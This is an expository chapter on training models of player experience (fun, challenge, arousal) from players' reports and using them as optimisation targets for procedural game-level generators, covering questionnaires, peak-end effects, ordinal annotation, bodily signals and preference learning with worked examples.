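# Learned Models of Player Experience as Targets for Optimisation

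## What it means to optimise against a model of experience

An experience model is a learned function that predicts how people will describe an experience, such as how fun a game level was or how hard a puzzle felt. Researchers build one by collecting these descriptions and fitting a program to predict them from the content, the person's behaviour, or both. They can then use a second program, a generator, to search for new content that the model scores highly. Most of this work concerns video games, where developers have used programs to build parts of their games since *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984), a practice known as procedural content generation. Whether the search finds content people enjoy depends on how good the model is, and a model that predicts well can still be a poor target for the search.

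Suppose a studio has a jumping game with forty hand-made levels. Two hundred people each play two of them and say which was more fun. The studio describes every level by a few numbers (gaps, enemies, coins) and trains a model to give the higher score to the level each person picked. The model can then score any level, including levels that nobody has played. A generator makes a thousand random levels and scores them with the model. It keeps the fifty with the highest scores, alters each of them slightly and scores the results, then repeats these steps a few hundred times. The studio releases the highest-scoring level.

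The model is a function m(c) of the content c, or m(c, p) if it also accounts for the player p, and the generator searches for the c that maximises m. The attraction is that nobody has to play during the search. Computing a score takes almost no time, while a playtest (a session in which people play the game so that its makers can learn how it comes across) takes an afternoon. *The experience-driven perspective*, by Shaker, Togelius and Yannakakis, describes the same loop for a physics puzzle game: a model learns how engaging players find individual puzzles, and an evolutionary search then generates new puzzles, favouring those with the highest predicted engagement.

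A preference model is similar to a model of experience. Researchers train it to score items people preferred above items they rejected, and call it a reward model when they use its scores to train an AI system. The studio's question, "Which was more fun?", is near the border between the two. Players who answer it are reporting on two experiences, but the answer looks like a choice, and game researchers commonly call such answers "preferences". Players who answer "Which would you like to play again?" are stating an actual preference. The mathematics of training can be identical in both cases, but the score represents experience in the first and preference in the second.

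### Experience, report, preference and behaviour

The output of a model of player experience might represent the player's experience, report, preference or behaviour. The experience is what playing is like for the person as it happens, and the report is what the person says about it. The preference is a choice of one item over another, for whatever reason. The behaviour is what an observer or a log file can record, such as minutes played or jumps missed. These four usually vary together, so it is easy to overlook cases where they don't.

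What a player reports, which level she chooses to replay and how long the log says she played can each change while her enjoyment stays the same. For example, Ruth plays levels A and B for six minutes each, enjoys B more, says so, and would choose to play B again. If the designer of level A stood beside her as she answered, she might say out of politeness that A was more fun. This would change only her report. If she instead learned that next week's tournament uses level A, she might choose A for the practice while still truthfully saying that B was more fun. If she left B paused for ten minutes to answer the phone, the log would show sixteen minutes for B, and a studio that treats playing time as enjoyment would count the phone call as enjoyment of the level.

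A change in the experience alone is harder to picture. Suppose that the middle of B bored her for two minutes, but she kept running and jumping at her usual rate, and a good ending made her forget the boredom before anyone asked. Her answer, her choice and her log would be the same as if she had never been bored, even though she was.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives a purer version from economics, in which a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His "decision utility", the weight that an outcome carries in his choices, is the same for both toasters, but his "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain itself, differs. He gasps and pulls his hand away when he is shocked, so his behaviour reveals a difference that his choices do not, and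 there is therefore no fixed order of trust among the four. Malone, whose theory of fun is discussed below, worried about the reverse case in teaching games. If a wrong answer sets off an interesting enough catastrophe, as in Hangman, children may answer wrongly on purpose to see it, and a log of their answers would make them appear to be struggling.

Kahneman and his co-authors argue that experience can be measured even though it is private, which would mean that choices are not all there is to model. Psychologists routinely measure loudness and felt warmth, which are also private, because the curves relating reported intensity to physical intensity look much alike from one person to the next. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that the same holds for the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Their argument is good for sugar and shocks but weaker for fun, since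 a level has no physical magnitude against which to plot the reports. They also restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already picked out experience as a relevant standard. A studio might reasonably make that judgement about a game, though a school might not make it about a lesson.

Asking people about their experience influences what they report. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), a paper on human–computer interaction, argues that the method of elicitation greatly influences what people say they want, and that equating what they want with behavioural measures of engagement (continued involvement, such as time spent or return visits) does not solve the problem. Questionnaires differ considerably in how much they influence the answers.

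In *How to Model and Augment Player Satisfaction*, Yannakakis (2008) describes the output of an experience model as "numerical correlates of expressed user entertainment preferences" rather than approximations of a mental state. He adds that these correlates can still be used to generate enjoyable play. That follows only if the correlation holds during optimisation, and a generator searching for extreme scores might break it.

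### Proxies, and the question in two parts

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they want. The studio wants levels that are fun to play, but it optimises a prediction of players' reports of fun, which is two steps away from the fun itself. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. The law has several forms, which differ in why the measure stops tracking. Overoptimisation is optimising a proxy past the point where the wanted quantity stops improving and begins to fall.

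All of this can happen in good faith. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a guest at a party who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. In their mathematical model, the host is a platform that runs an online feed and sincerely wants its users to be happy. After each item, the viewer has had enough with probability 1 − q, and gains nothing from any later item. Each item also has a probability p of setting off an impulse that makes the viewer continue to the next one, whether or not they have had enough. An item is worth v on average while the viewer still wants more, but watching any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing.

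Under these assumptions, the average session contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. The viewer's net gain is v/(1 − q) minus W times the total number of items. With the invented values v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the viewer sees eleven items on average, wants ten of them, and has a net gain of 9.

| Change to the feed | Average session | Viewer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
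| None | 11 items | 9 |
| Stronger impulse (p rises to 0.9) | 19 items | 1 |
| Better content (viewer wants 18 items) | 19 items | 17 |

Session length rises by the same amount in both altered feeds, so a platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If p rises slightly more, to 0.92, the net gain turns negative. A viewer who can foresee this stops visiting altogether, so engagement rises until it suddenly collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more engagement can mean happier or unhappier users, depending on the direction in which the content changed. A generator changes the content in whichever direction raises the score.

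The jumping game can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the forty hand-made levels had between five and thirty coins each, and people tended to pick the ones with more, perhaps because the designers had placed coins along routes that were already interesting. The model learns to add a little to the score for every coin. The unconstrained generator then produces a flat corridor with four hundred coins in it. If the studio had set aside ten of its levels to check the model, it would have found nothing wrong, because those levels also had between five and thirty coins.

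To be good enough, the model must predict people's reports both on ordinary content, made before anyone consulted the model, and on content that a generator chose *because* the model scores it highly. Write the score as m(c) = r(c) + e(c), where r(c) is the report that people would give on average for content c and e(c) is the model's error. The search raises m, whether the increase comes from r or from e. Across many ordinary levels the errors may be small and roughly cancel, but they will not cancel at the top of a long ranking, because a level gets there partly by having an error in its favour. Good predictions on ordinary levels are therefore evidence about chosen levels only to the extent that the two are similar, which depends on how hard the generator searches. Even a model that passed both tests could be trusted only as a predictor of reports, and how well those reports reflect experience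 would still need to be established.

### Theories of fun, and the framework of 2011

Theories of fun long predate models trained on it. In *What Makes Things Fun to Learn?*, Malone (1980) set out what he called his intuitions about computer games under three headings: challenge, fantasy and curiosity. A game is challenging if it offers a goal that the player is not certain to reach. It involves fantasy if it evokes objects or social situations that are not actually present, and Malone expected different people to want different fantasies. To arouse curiosity, its surroundings must be neither too simple nor too complicated for what the player already knows. Complexity therefore differs from challenge in that it depends on what the player can understand rather than what they can do.

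The intuitions were based on studies. *Microcomputers in Education* (Malone and Levin, 1983) reports that Malone surveyed children's preferences and removed features one at a time from popular games such as *Breakout* to see which mattered most to their appeal. This is already part of the optimisation loop, with the researcher in place of the learned model. Malone also conjectured that decorative sound and graphics raise a game's initial interest but quickly become boring. If he was right, a model trained on reports from first sessions will overrate decoration, and a generator optimised against that model will produce too much of it.

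The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called complete absorption in an activity "flow". *The Conditions of Flow*, a chapter of his 1990 book, plots challenge against skill and follows a boy called Alex who is learning tennis. At first Alex can barely hit the ball over the net, which is hard enough to be enjoyable. As he improves he gets bored, and against a much stronger opponent he gets anxious. He returns to flow by finding a harder goal or by gaining skill, and then the cycle starts again. Because the best level of challenge changes as Alex improves, an experience model that scores content alone misses the player's skill. Flow also depends on the challenge and skill that people *perceive*. Csikszentmihalyi warns that taking part in a flow activity does not guarantee the experience, and gives the example of a professional footballer who is bored and thinking about his contract. Shaker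 and colleagues add that flow, as games usually borrow it, covers only challenge, one of several dimensions of player experience.

The game designer Raph Koster argues that fun is the feeling of learning. In his account, games are systems that help people learn patterns, and fun is the brain's reward for continuing to learn. In his 2012 talk *Theory of Fun 10 Years Later*, he denies that this is the same idea as flow and acknowledges how much it leaves out. He counts social life and physical skill as fun to the extent that they are things to master. He excludes delight, which he regards as passing recognition, and comfort, which he calls one of several "perfectly valid" reasons to play that have nothing to do with fun. In *GDC talk: Revisiting Fun*, Koster (2024) says the theory went from controversial to dogma to, for many people, obvious.

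A narrow definition of fun is useful in a theory but awkward in a measurement, because people who answer "which was more fun?" use the word in their own sense, which includes comfort and delight. A model trained on their answers learns that sense, whatever the designer meant by fun. A designer can instead skip the answers and optimise for the theory directly. *PlayCraft* (2026) does this by taking mastery as its design goal and using an AI player's improvement over repeated attempts to stand in for it. That measure is a proxy for fun, but it is not an experience model in the sense used here, because it uses no reports from people.

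*Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2011) gave the loop its standard description, which remains a reference point. A recent survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), still lists the approach as a player model linked to content optimisation. Yannakakis and Togelius's later synopsis, *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation (Extended Abstract)*, divides the approach into four components. The first models experience as a function of the content and the player. The second turns that model into a measure of content quality. The third represents content in a form that a search can work on (the studio's counts of gaps, enemies and coins), and the fourth is the generator.

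A direct quality measure, like the studio's, computes a score from features of the content. A simulation-based measure scores what happens when an artificial agent plays the content, and an interactive measure gets its score from real people as they play. A direct measure may be based on a designer's theory, such as Malone's or Koster's, or on data collected from players.

Yannakakis and Togelius define player experience to include behaviour during play as well as emotion and thought, so their framework does not draw the distinction in Ruth's case between what a player does and how the game feels. On their definition, a model that predicts only behaviour is already a model of experience, and the question of whether the behaviour tells us anything about how the game felt does not arise. They do say that models built on gameplay data often rest on strong assumptions about how actions relate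 to experience. They also call the design of the quality measure an ill-posed problem, because the designer must decide what to optimise, such as entertainment, frustration or challenge, before deciding how to formalise it. The studio with the jumping game made that first decision, probably without noticing, when it put the word "fun" in its questionnaire.

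## Choosing which experience to measure and how to ask about it

The studio made three choices by asking the single question "Which was more fun?" The model would learn fun, players would be asked after both levels were over, and they could answer only by naming one of the levels. Changing any of these choices gives a model of something else, even with the same forty levels and two hundred players.

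### Which quality

Fun is the natural first choice and also the vaguest. Researchers disagree about what goes into it, so two models of fun may have little in common. Yannakakis and Hallam review the competing accounts in *Capturing Player Enjoyment in Computer Games*. Malone holds that satisfaction comes partly from the right level of challenge, while a study by Choi and colleagues treats challenge and satisfaction as independent. Choi's team also found that vividness and imagination mattered more to players of strategy simulations, and challenge and satisfaction more to players of role-playing games. Yannakakis and Hallam themselves define fun as the interest, curiosity and intrigue that come from the player's contest with the game's opponents, and they leave out the social side.

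Researchers can also measure narrower qualities of experience. Arousal is how stirred up a person is, pleasantly or not. People can track it from second to second, but an arousal score doesn't distinguish delight from dread. Challenge is something a designer can adjust, though players may love a game that hardly challenges them. A measure of immersion captures absorption, so it misses people who are happily playing while half-watching television. Meaning covers what a player may still care about next month, but an excellent puzzle game can have almost none of it. Enjoyment is closest to what the studio wants, but a score for it is the least help in deciding what to change.

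Another drawback of abstract qualities is that they give noisier data than concrete ones, even though they are usually what people care about. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (2026) identifies abstractness as the factor that moves a group of annotators from agreement to lasting disagreement.

Researchers' habits also influence which experience gets measured. Tyack and Mekler (2021) argue in *Off-Peak* that games research in human–computer interaction has concentrated on peak experiences such as flow and neglected ordinary play. A studio that borrows its target from that research will tend to score levels on intensity, so its generator won't be optimised to make the mild, pleasant levels that some people want after work.

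### What the questionnaires measure

A questionnaire can measure several qualities at once. *Development and validation of the player experience inventory* (Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues) describes one with thirty statements, three for each of ten qualities, which players rate for agreement. Five of the qualities relate closely to the game's design: ease of control, challenge, progress feedback, clarity of goals and rules, and audiovisual appeal. The other five are feelings that may follow from these: meaning, mastery, immersion, autonomy and curiosity. For example, "I was fully focused on the game" measures immersion, and "The game felt relevant to me" measures meaning.

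Enjoyment is not one of the ten things the inventory (PXI) measures. Its developers measured enjoyment separately, with items such as "I liked playing the game", and found that the design-level scores predicted it with a standardised coefficient of 0.61. The coefficient fell to 0.30 when they controlled for the five feelings. They infer that good controls and clear goals produce enjoyment partly by producing feelings like mastery. That is plausible, but most of the data came from people who answered all the items in one sitting about one game they remembered, and people who liked their game may well have given it higher ratings on every item.

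The PXI's challenge items measure how well the challenge fits the player. One of them reads "The challenges in the game were at the right level of difficulty for me", so a low score could come from a game that was too easy or too hard. A studio that wants to measure the *amount* of challenge needs a scale like CORGIS, which Denisova, Cairns and colleagues (2019) developed in *Measuring Perceived Challenge in Digital Games*. A generator maximising the PXI score would try to match the difficulty to the player, while one maximising a CORGIS score would make the game as hard as it could, though both could be described as optimising challenge.

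CORGIS covers four types of challenge. Performative challenge tests speed and accuracy, and cognitive challenge tests memory, planning and problem-solving. Emotional challenge comes from difficult material, strong characters or ambiguity, and players can't overcome it with dexterity. The fourth type is decision-making. Denisova and colleagues had classed hard decisions as emotional challenge when they reviewed the literature. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, on 394 responses, and decision-making formed a separate component. They also distinguish challenge from difficulty, which other researchers have defined as the probability of failing a task. A log file can supply that probability but not the challenge, since a slow story about a dying friend may be very hard to get through and impossible to fail.

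Questionnaires need to be tested to see whether they measure what their headings name, and those used for games have a poor record. The Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ), one of the most widely used, has seven headings, including flow, immersion, competence and challenge. Vanden Abeele and colleagues report that when Law and colleagues tested it in 2018, they found that its factor structure "is not stable", meaning that the questions did not reliably fall into the seven groups. Also in 2018, Johnson and colleagues ran factor analyses on the GEQ and the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction questionnaire (PENS). The results did not fully support the intended structure of either, and the GEQ did worse. Johnson later helped develop the PXI, so he is not neutral, but Law was not involved in developing it.

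A learned model's accuracy does not show whether the questions measure the intended experience. Suppose that the flow questions and the immersion questions both measure players' general liking for the game. A model could then predict "flow" scores very well, but a studio that optimised for those scores would be optimising general liking rather than flow.

The PXI has done better on these tests. Across 529 respondents, its thirty items fell into the ten intended groups. Its mastery scores also correlated at 0.79 and 0.88 with PENS competence, although Johnson had questioned the structure of PENS. The respondents were mostly young men. The developers left out social play and story because many games have neither, so a studio making a cooperative adventure would need to add and validate its own questions about them.

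### During play, just after, or days later

*Back to Bentham?* also distinguishes two ways of valuing an episode. Its total utility is the sum of how good or bad each moment was, weighted by how long the moment lasted. Its remembered utility is the value the person gives it in retrospect. The two can differ because people don't judge a past episode by adding up its moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for sixty seconds and then for thirty more, while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. The peak-end rule, a simple approximation, says that people judge an episode by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and largely ignore its duration.

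To see how this affects a rating, suppose that the table shows Ruth's enjoyment minute by minute, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that she rates each session afterwards exactly as the rule predicts.

| Session | Enjoyment in each minute | Total | Rating by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 33 | 9 |
| Falling | 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 33 | 5.5 |
| Rising, with a minute added | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 5 | 38 | 7 |

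The first two sessions contain the same minutes in opposite orders, so their totals are equal, but Ruth rates one of them 3.5 points higher. The third session is the same as the first plus a minute she moderately enjoyed, but she rates it two points lower. A generator working from a model of these ratings would cut that minute.

Real players follow the peak-end rule less consistently. *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games* (2016) tested it by changing the order of easy and hard stretches in otherwise identical games. The first experiment used a matching game like *Bejeweled* and a point-and-click reaction game, and the second used a shootout in which the researchers varied the balance between challenge and skill. Players' memory of how challenging a game had been depended strongly on its peak and its end. The effects on fun, enjoyment and willingness to play again were sometimes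 significant in the predicted direction and sometimes not significant, but never in the opposite direction. The effect shown in the table is therefore a reasonable concern for after-play ratings of challenge, while for ratings of fun it is possible but not necessarily typical. CORGIS is also an after-play questionnaire, and *Measuring*, a guide to its use, recommends giving it immediately after the session.

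Asking during play avoids the distortions of memory but interrupts the experience being measured, and a player who must rate her immersion every two minutes will be less immersed. Vanden Abeele and colleagues compared people who filled in the PXI straight after playing with people who answered about a game they remembered. The items fell into the same ten groups in both samples, but how strongly individual items were linked to their groups differed significantly. The researchers suspect this is because the two samples had played different kinds of games, but say that this is speculation. Until a study separates the effect of delay from the effect of game type, mixing immediate and delayed answers in one training set is a risk.

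When players are asked long enough after playing, their answers no longer describe any particular session. In *Your Gameplay Says It All*, Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019) modelled the motivation of players of *Tom Clancy's The Division*, an online shooter. The game's logs ran from 2016 to 2018, and the players separately answered a questionnaire about competence, autonomy, relatedness and presence in 2018. Melhart and colleagues point out that the answers measure a general disposition. That may be just what a publisher wants to know about its customers, but a generator can't use it to determine which of two missions went better.

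Which kind of value to use depends on the purpose. A player deciding whether to buy the sequel relies on her memory of the game, so remembered enjoyment is probably the better guide to her decision. If the studio cares whether her evening was well spent, her experience during play matters, including the parts she has forgotten.

### Ratings, comparisons and traces

The remaining choice is the form of the answer. A rating puts one experience on a scale, such as 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "extremely". Ratings are quick, and a player can rate a game level without having seen any other. But people use scales differently. One player may give a 4 where another would give a 5 for the same experience, some never use the ends of the scale, and what a player means by a 4 may drift over an afternoon.

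In a forced comparison, the researcher asks the player which of two experiences had more of the quality. In the two-option version, the player must choose the first or the second even if she has no preference, and the data don't show that her answer was a guess. The four-option version adds "both equally" and "neither", which distinguishes a pair of levels that were both fun from a pair that were both dull.

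In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam asked the same players both to rate games and to choose between them. In the first study, 76 children aged eight to ten played ninety-second versions of Bug-Smasher, a physical game on interactive floor tiles. They rated each version on a thermometer drawing called the "funometer", in half-point steps up to ten, and after each pair they said which version had been more fun. The two ratings were equal in 35 of the 105 valid pairs, so the ratings did not order a third of the pairs even though the scale had about twenty steps. In the other pairs, ratings and choices mostly matched. The coefficient of agreement was 0.857, which by definition means matches in about 93% of the pairs, but the paper also gives a mismatch rate of 16.6% and does not reconcile the two figures.

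The children played the versions in both orders, which allowed a check for order bias. Their ratings significantly favoured whichever game they had played second, but their choices showed no significant order effect. In the second study, 36 adults played *Maze-Ball*, a chase through a maze, and reported on seven feelings. Ratings and choices agreed on about 96% of pairs for fun but only 81% for anxiety. Order effects were significant in the ratings of fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, but not in the choices for any feeling. The samples were small, and neither method showed an order effect when all seven feelings were pooled, so this is only moderate evidence for asking players to choose rather than rate. The results do show that the method matters less for fun than for vaguer states.

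Ratings and comparisons reduce a session to a single answer, whereas a continuous trace shows how the experience changed over time. *RankTrace* (Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis, 2017) introduced a tool for recording such traces. A player finishes a level, then watches a recording of it and turns a wheel up or down, like a volume knob, as she remembers the tension rising and falling. The program takes four readings a second and keeps the trace so far on screen. The scale has no upper or lower limit; in a pilot with a bounded version, several people reached the limit and wanted to keep turning.

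Annotating a recording doesn't interrupt the player's game, but she still relies on memory, prompted by the video, and she already knows how the level ended. Tracing takes as long as playing did, and she can trace only one quality per viewing. The method is still practical at a fair scale. For *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021), 124 people used RankTrace to trace arousal in more than 1,100 videos from nine games.

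### Order or amount

Many of these researchers hold that experience is better recorded as a ranking than as an amount. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) makes the fullest case for this. It relies on Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, developed in the mid-twentieth century, which holds that people judge each experience against a running average of earlier ones. If that is right, a 7 at the start of a session and a 7 at the end do not mean the same thing, and averaging them is a mistake. Asking players to compare experiences instead makes the reference point explicit.

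They also have evidence about reliability. In one study, several people traced the emotions in the same recordings on a bounded scale. They agreed very well about how pleasant a recording was on average, with a reliability coefficient of 0.92 (researchers usually want at least 0.7), but poorly about how large the rises and falls in pleasantness were (0.49 and 0.45). *Grounding truth via ordinal annotation* (2015) found significantly better agreement when people marked only the direction of a change than when they traced its level. Camilleri and colleagues trained a model of arousal on some games and tested it on another. The model beat chance only when they ranked moments by how fast the trace was changing, rather than by its average height.

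This evidence is strongest for changes within a session. The studio asks about whole levels, and for those the tracers' coefficient of 0.92 suggests that plain averages can be reliable. For single judgements, numerical ratings of how intense an emotion was had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.87. Graded comparisons, in which people say which of two cases was stronger and roughly by how much, were moderately more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.98.

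The same experiments are evidence against the claim in the paper's title that emotions are ordinal by nature. The scales that researchers reconstructed from graded comparisons passed tests for metric structure, meaning that distances along them behaved like true amounts. Yannakakis and colleagues acknowledge that, at least for intensity, the problem seems to lie in putting a number on the experience rather than in the experience itself. So there is good evidence that people *report* order more reliably than amount. Whether emotions themselves are ordinal is a separate question that a studio does not need to answer.

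A studio that records only which of two levels each player preferred can't tell whether the preferred level was good or just the better of two bad ones. It also can't tell a slight preference from a strong one, which becomes a serious problem when it adds up answers from different people. For example, if sixty players find level A very slightly more fun than B, and forty find A miserable and B delightful, A wins by sixty to forty, even though most designers who knew how strong the preferences were would release B.

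Yannakakis and colleagues reply that rankings still capture intensity if the comparators are well chosen, and that a model trained on ranks outputs a number anyway. But the rankings don't establish what value of that number makes a level worth playing. Explicit anchors, which they also suggest, are a better remedy. If every player also compares the new level with one that the studio already knows is decent, the answers show whether players find the new level better or worse than that one. Another objection is the number of comparisons, since n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 780 for forty levels. The reply to this objection is stronger, because sorting methods can recover a good ranking from a fraction of those pairs.

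A common compromise is to collect ratings and keep only their order. Melhart and colleagues did this with the questionnaire from *The Division*, comparing every player's score with every other player's, and say that it effectively eliminates reporting biases. It can do so only in part, because ranking one player's 4 above another player's 3 assumes that both use the scale alike. The ordinal approach is meant to avoid that assumption, which is unnecessary when ranking a single player's own ratings.

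### Wanting, liking and hours played

Ruth might choose the less enjoyable level to practise for a tournament, but people can also choose what they enjoy less without any such reason. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and argue that different brain systems produce them. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek out food, yet they make the same facial expressions of pleasure as other rats when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. The guest with the bowl of potato chips is closer to the opposite case, wanting without liking. A game with a daily reward that expires at midnight can make a player want to log in, even though she may like nothing about the ten minutes that follow.

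Liking and wanting usually go together. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* found that how much people said they liked items predicted their later choices better than how much they said they would pay. The danger is in the minority of cases where liking and wanting differ, because rewarding a generator for replay choices can push it towards those cases.

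Hours played are an even less direct measure of liking. Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Video Games Is Unlikely to Impact Well-Being*, combined publishers' logs with repeated surveys of almost 39,000 players of seven games. They found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse over the following weeks. Using logs avoids relying on players' estimates of their own playing time, which are inaccurate. However, the study measured general well-being, and a player can enjoy a game for an evening without any change in life satisfaction.

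Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, measured mood within individual play sessions. They used a research edition of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning dirty objects with a jet of water, in which players reported their mood on a sliding scale. Across 8,695 players and more than 67,000 sessions, mood was 0.034 higher during play than at the start of a session, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that about 72% of similar players experience some improvement in mood, and that most of it comes in the first fifteen minutes.

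The improvement in mood is small, and the study had no comparison group doing something else, so part of it may be the relief of sitting down after work. The players had also chosen this game and volunteered for the research. Still, the timing of the improvement suggests that playing time may be a poor measure of good experience. If most of the improvement comes in the first 15 minutes, a design change that lengthens sessions from one hour to two doubles playing time but may add almost nothing to players' moods.

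### What the body adds

Bodily signals are attractive because they can be measured without questioning the player. A wristband records sweat on the skin continuously, without interrupting play, and the player cannot change the result out of politeness. It might have detected the two boring minutes in the middle of level B that Ruth later forgot. Yannakakis and Hallam cite experiments in which children's average heart rate correlated significantly with how entertaining they said a game was. But those children were running about in a physical playground, and a game that gets children to run faster may raise their heart rates and their enjoyment independently.

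Skin conductance mostly tracks arousal, so it has the same limitation as an arousal score. It is also only loosely related to the feelings people report. Lopes and colleagues recorded it from 14 people playing a haunted-house game, then had them trace their tension on RankTrace. The average height of the trace had essentially no relation to the short-term peaks in conductance. The trace's rate of change was more closely related, and most of its correlations were statistically significant, but they ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.19. Even the highest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ranks. In *AffectRankTrace*, 25 people wore sensors while playing a commercial horror game for 25 minutes. A model built from the sensor data and their annotations scored 0.63 to 0.66 for arousal, pleasure and dominance, where 1 is perfect.

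How to interpret these weak correlations depends on which measure one takes as the standard. Lopes and colleagues called skin conductance the "ground truth" and judged the players' traces by it, which makes the weak correlations a failing of the traces. Yannakakis, a co-author of that paper, later rejected this reasoning in work with Cowie and Busso. They argued that a bodily change is only one part of an emotion, so a measure of it cannot be the truth about the whole. The later position is more convincing. If a player truthfully says she was terrified but her palms were dry, the sensible conclusion is that fear does not always raise skin conductance.

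Vanden Abeele and colleagues similarly point out that play data in general can be ambiguous about experience. Sweatier palms might reflect deeper immersion or something else, and a higher kill-to-death ratio has no clear meaning for experience until the player explains it. Researchers can therefore use bodily signals to find out when something happened, but they still need the player's report to find out what it was.

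### Whether people know their own experience

All of this depends on people's answers, and there is a serious case that people misjudge their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who inspected four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. The children who rated the second Bug-Smasher game higher may similarly have been influenced by the order of the games without knowing it.

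In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make mistakes even about their current experience, when they reflect carefully and in good conditions. Many cannot say confidently whether an emotion they feel is more than a set of bodily sensations, or how much of their visual field is clear. If he is right, asking players about their experience during the game rather than afterwards removes errors of memory but not errors of introspection.

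Not all of these arguments apply to the studio's question. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about *why* they preferred a pair of stockings, but a studio does not need players' reasons. To find out whether coins make a level fun, it should vary the coins rather than ask players why they enjoyed it. Schwitzgebel's hardest cases concern the fine details of experience, and someone who cannot describe her boredom in detail may still know that she was bored. The stockings study is more troubling in another respect, because the layout produced the shoppers' stated preference.

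The better reason to use players' reports is that nothing else can replace them. Researchers considered other measures, such as sweat, heart rate or hours played, only because they matched what people said about some experience. Reports also appear to measure something, because different methods largely agree about fun, and what people say they like predicts what they choose. Researchers can also find many of the errors in reports and design studies to account for them, as Yannakakis and Hallam did by having children play each pair of games in both orders.

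Rating errors matter most for optimisation when they depend on the content. If a player rates every level two points too high, comparisons between levels are unaffected. But if a player's memory gives too much weight to endings, the ratings will favour levels with good endings, which a generator can produce without improving the rest of the level.

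## Training a model on players' reports and checking its accuracy

The studio then needs to turn its players' answers into a function that scores any level. The usual method is preference learning, which fits the function to comparisons such as "A was more fun than B". It works equally well on reports of challenge or tension, and on ratings that researchers have converted to rankings.

### From an answer to a score

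The studio first describes each session by a list of numbers, called features. Content features, such as the number of gaps, describe the level and are known before anyone plays it. Gameplay features, such as how often the player died, describe what one person did in the level. A generator sets the content features directly but can only influence the gameplay features, so a model that relies on gameplay features can't score a level until a person or a program has played it.

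The studio then chooses a scoring function s with adjustable weights. The simplest is a weighted sum of the features, while a neural network can represent more complicated relationships. The logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The loss for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the player's actual answer. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss over all answers.

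Suppose that partway through training the weights are −0.1 for each gap, 0.2 for each enemy and 0.05 for each coin.

| Level | Gaps | Enemies | Coins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 20 | 1.4 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.6 |

The difference is 0.8, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being the player's answer. The loss is 0.37 if she says A and 1.17 if she says B. If she says B, training changes each weight by a small step (0.01, say) times 0.69 times the amount by which B exceeds A on that feature. The weights become −0.086, 0.186 and 0.022, and the model now gives A a 65% chance. This answer more than halves the weight on coins, because the two levels differ most in their coin counts. Researchers usually rescale all the features to a common range first, so that a feature doesn't dominate just because its numbers are large.

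The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. If the score is a weighted sum, anything that is the same for both levels cancels out, including the player's age and skill. To learn that beginners enjoy narrow gaps and experts enjoy wide ones, the model needs a function in which the player's skill changes the effect of gap width, such as a network with a hidden layer.

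### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the players did. They measure it on answers kept out of training, since a flexible model can memorise the answers it was trained on. In cross-validation, they divide the data into several parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold.

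If the studio divides the pairs at random, the same players and levels may appear in both the training and test data. Holding out all of a player's data tests whether the model works for new players, and holding out all of a level's data tests whether it works for new levels. The studio needs both tests because its generator will make new levels for new customers.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline, the score of a method that requires no understanding. Guessing between two levels gets 50%. A simple rule such as "pick the level with more coins" or "pick whichever came second" will often do better, and the model should beat that too. When the model predicts ratings instead, the natural baseline is to predict the average rating every time.

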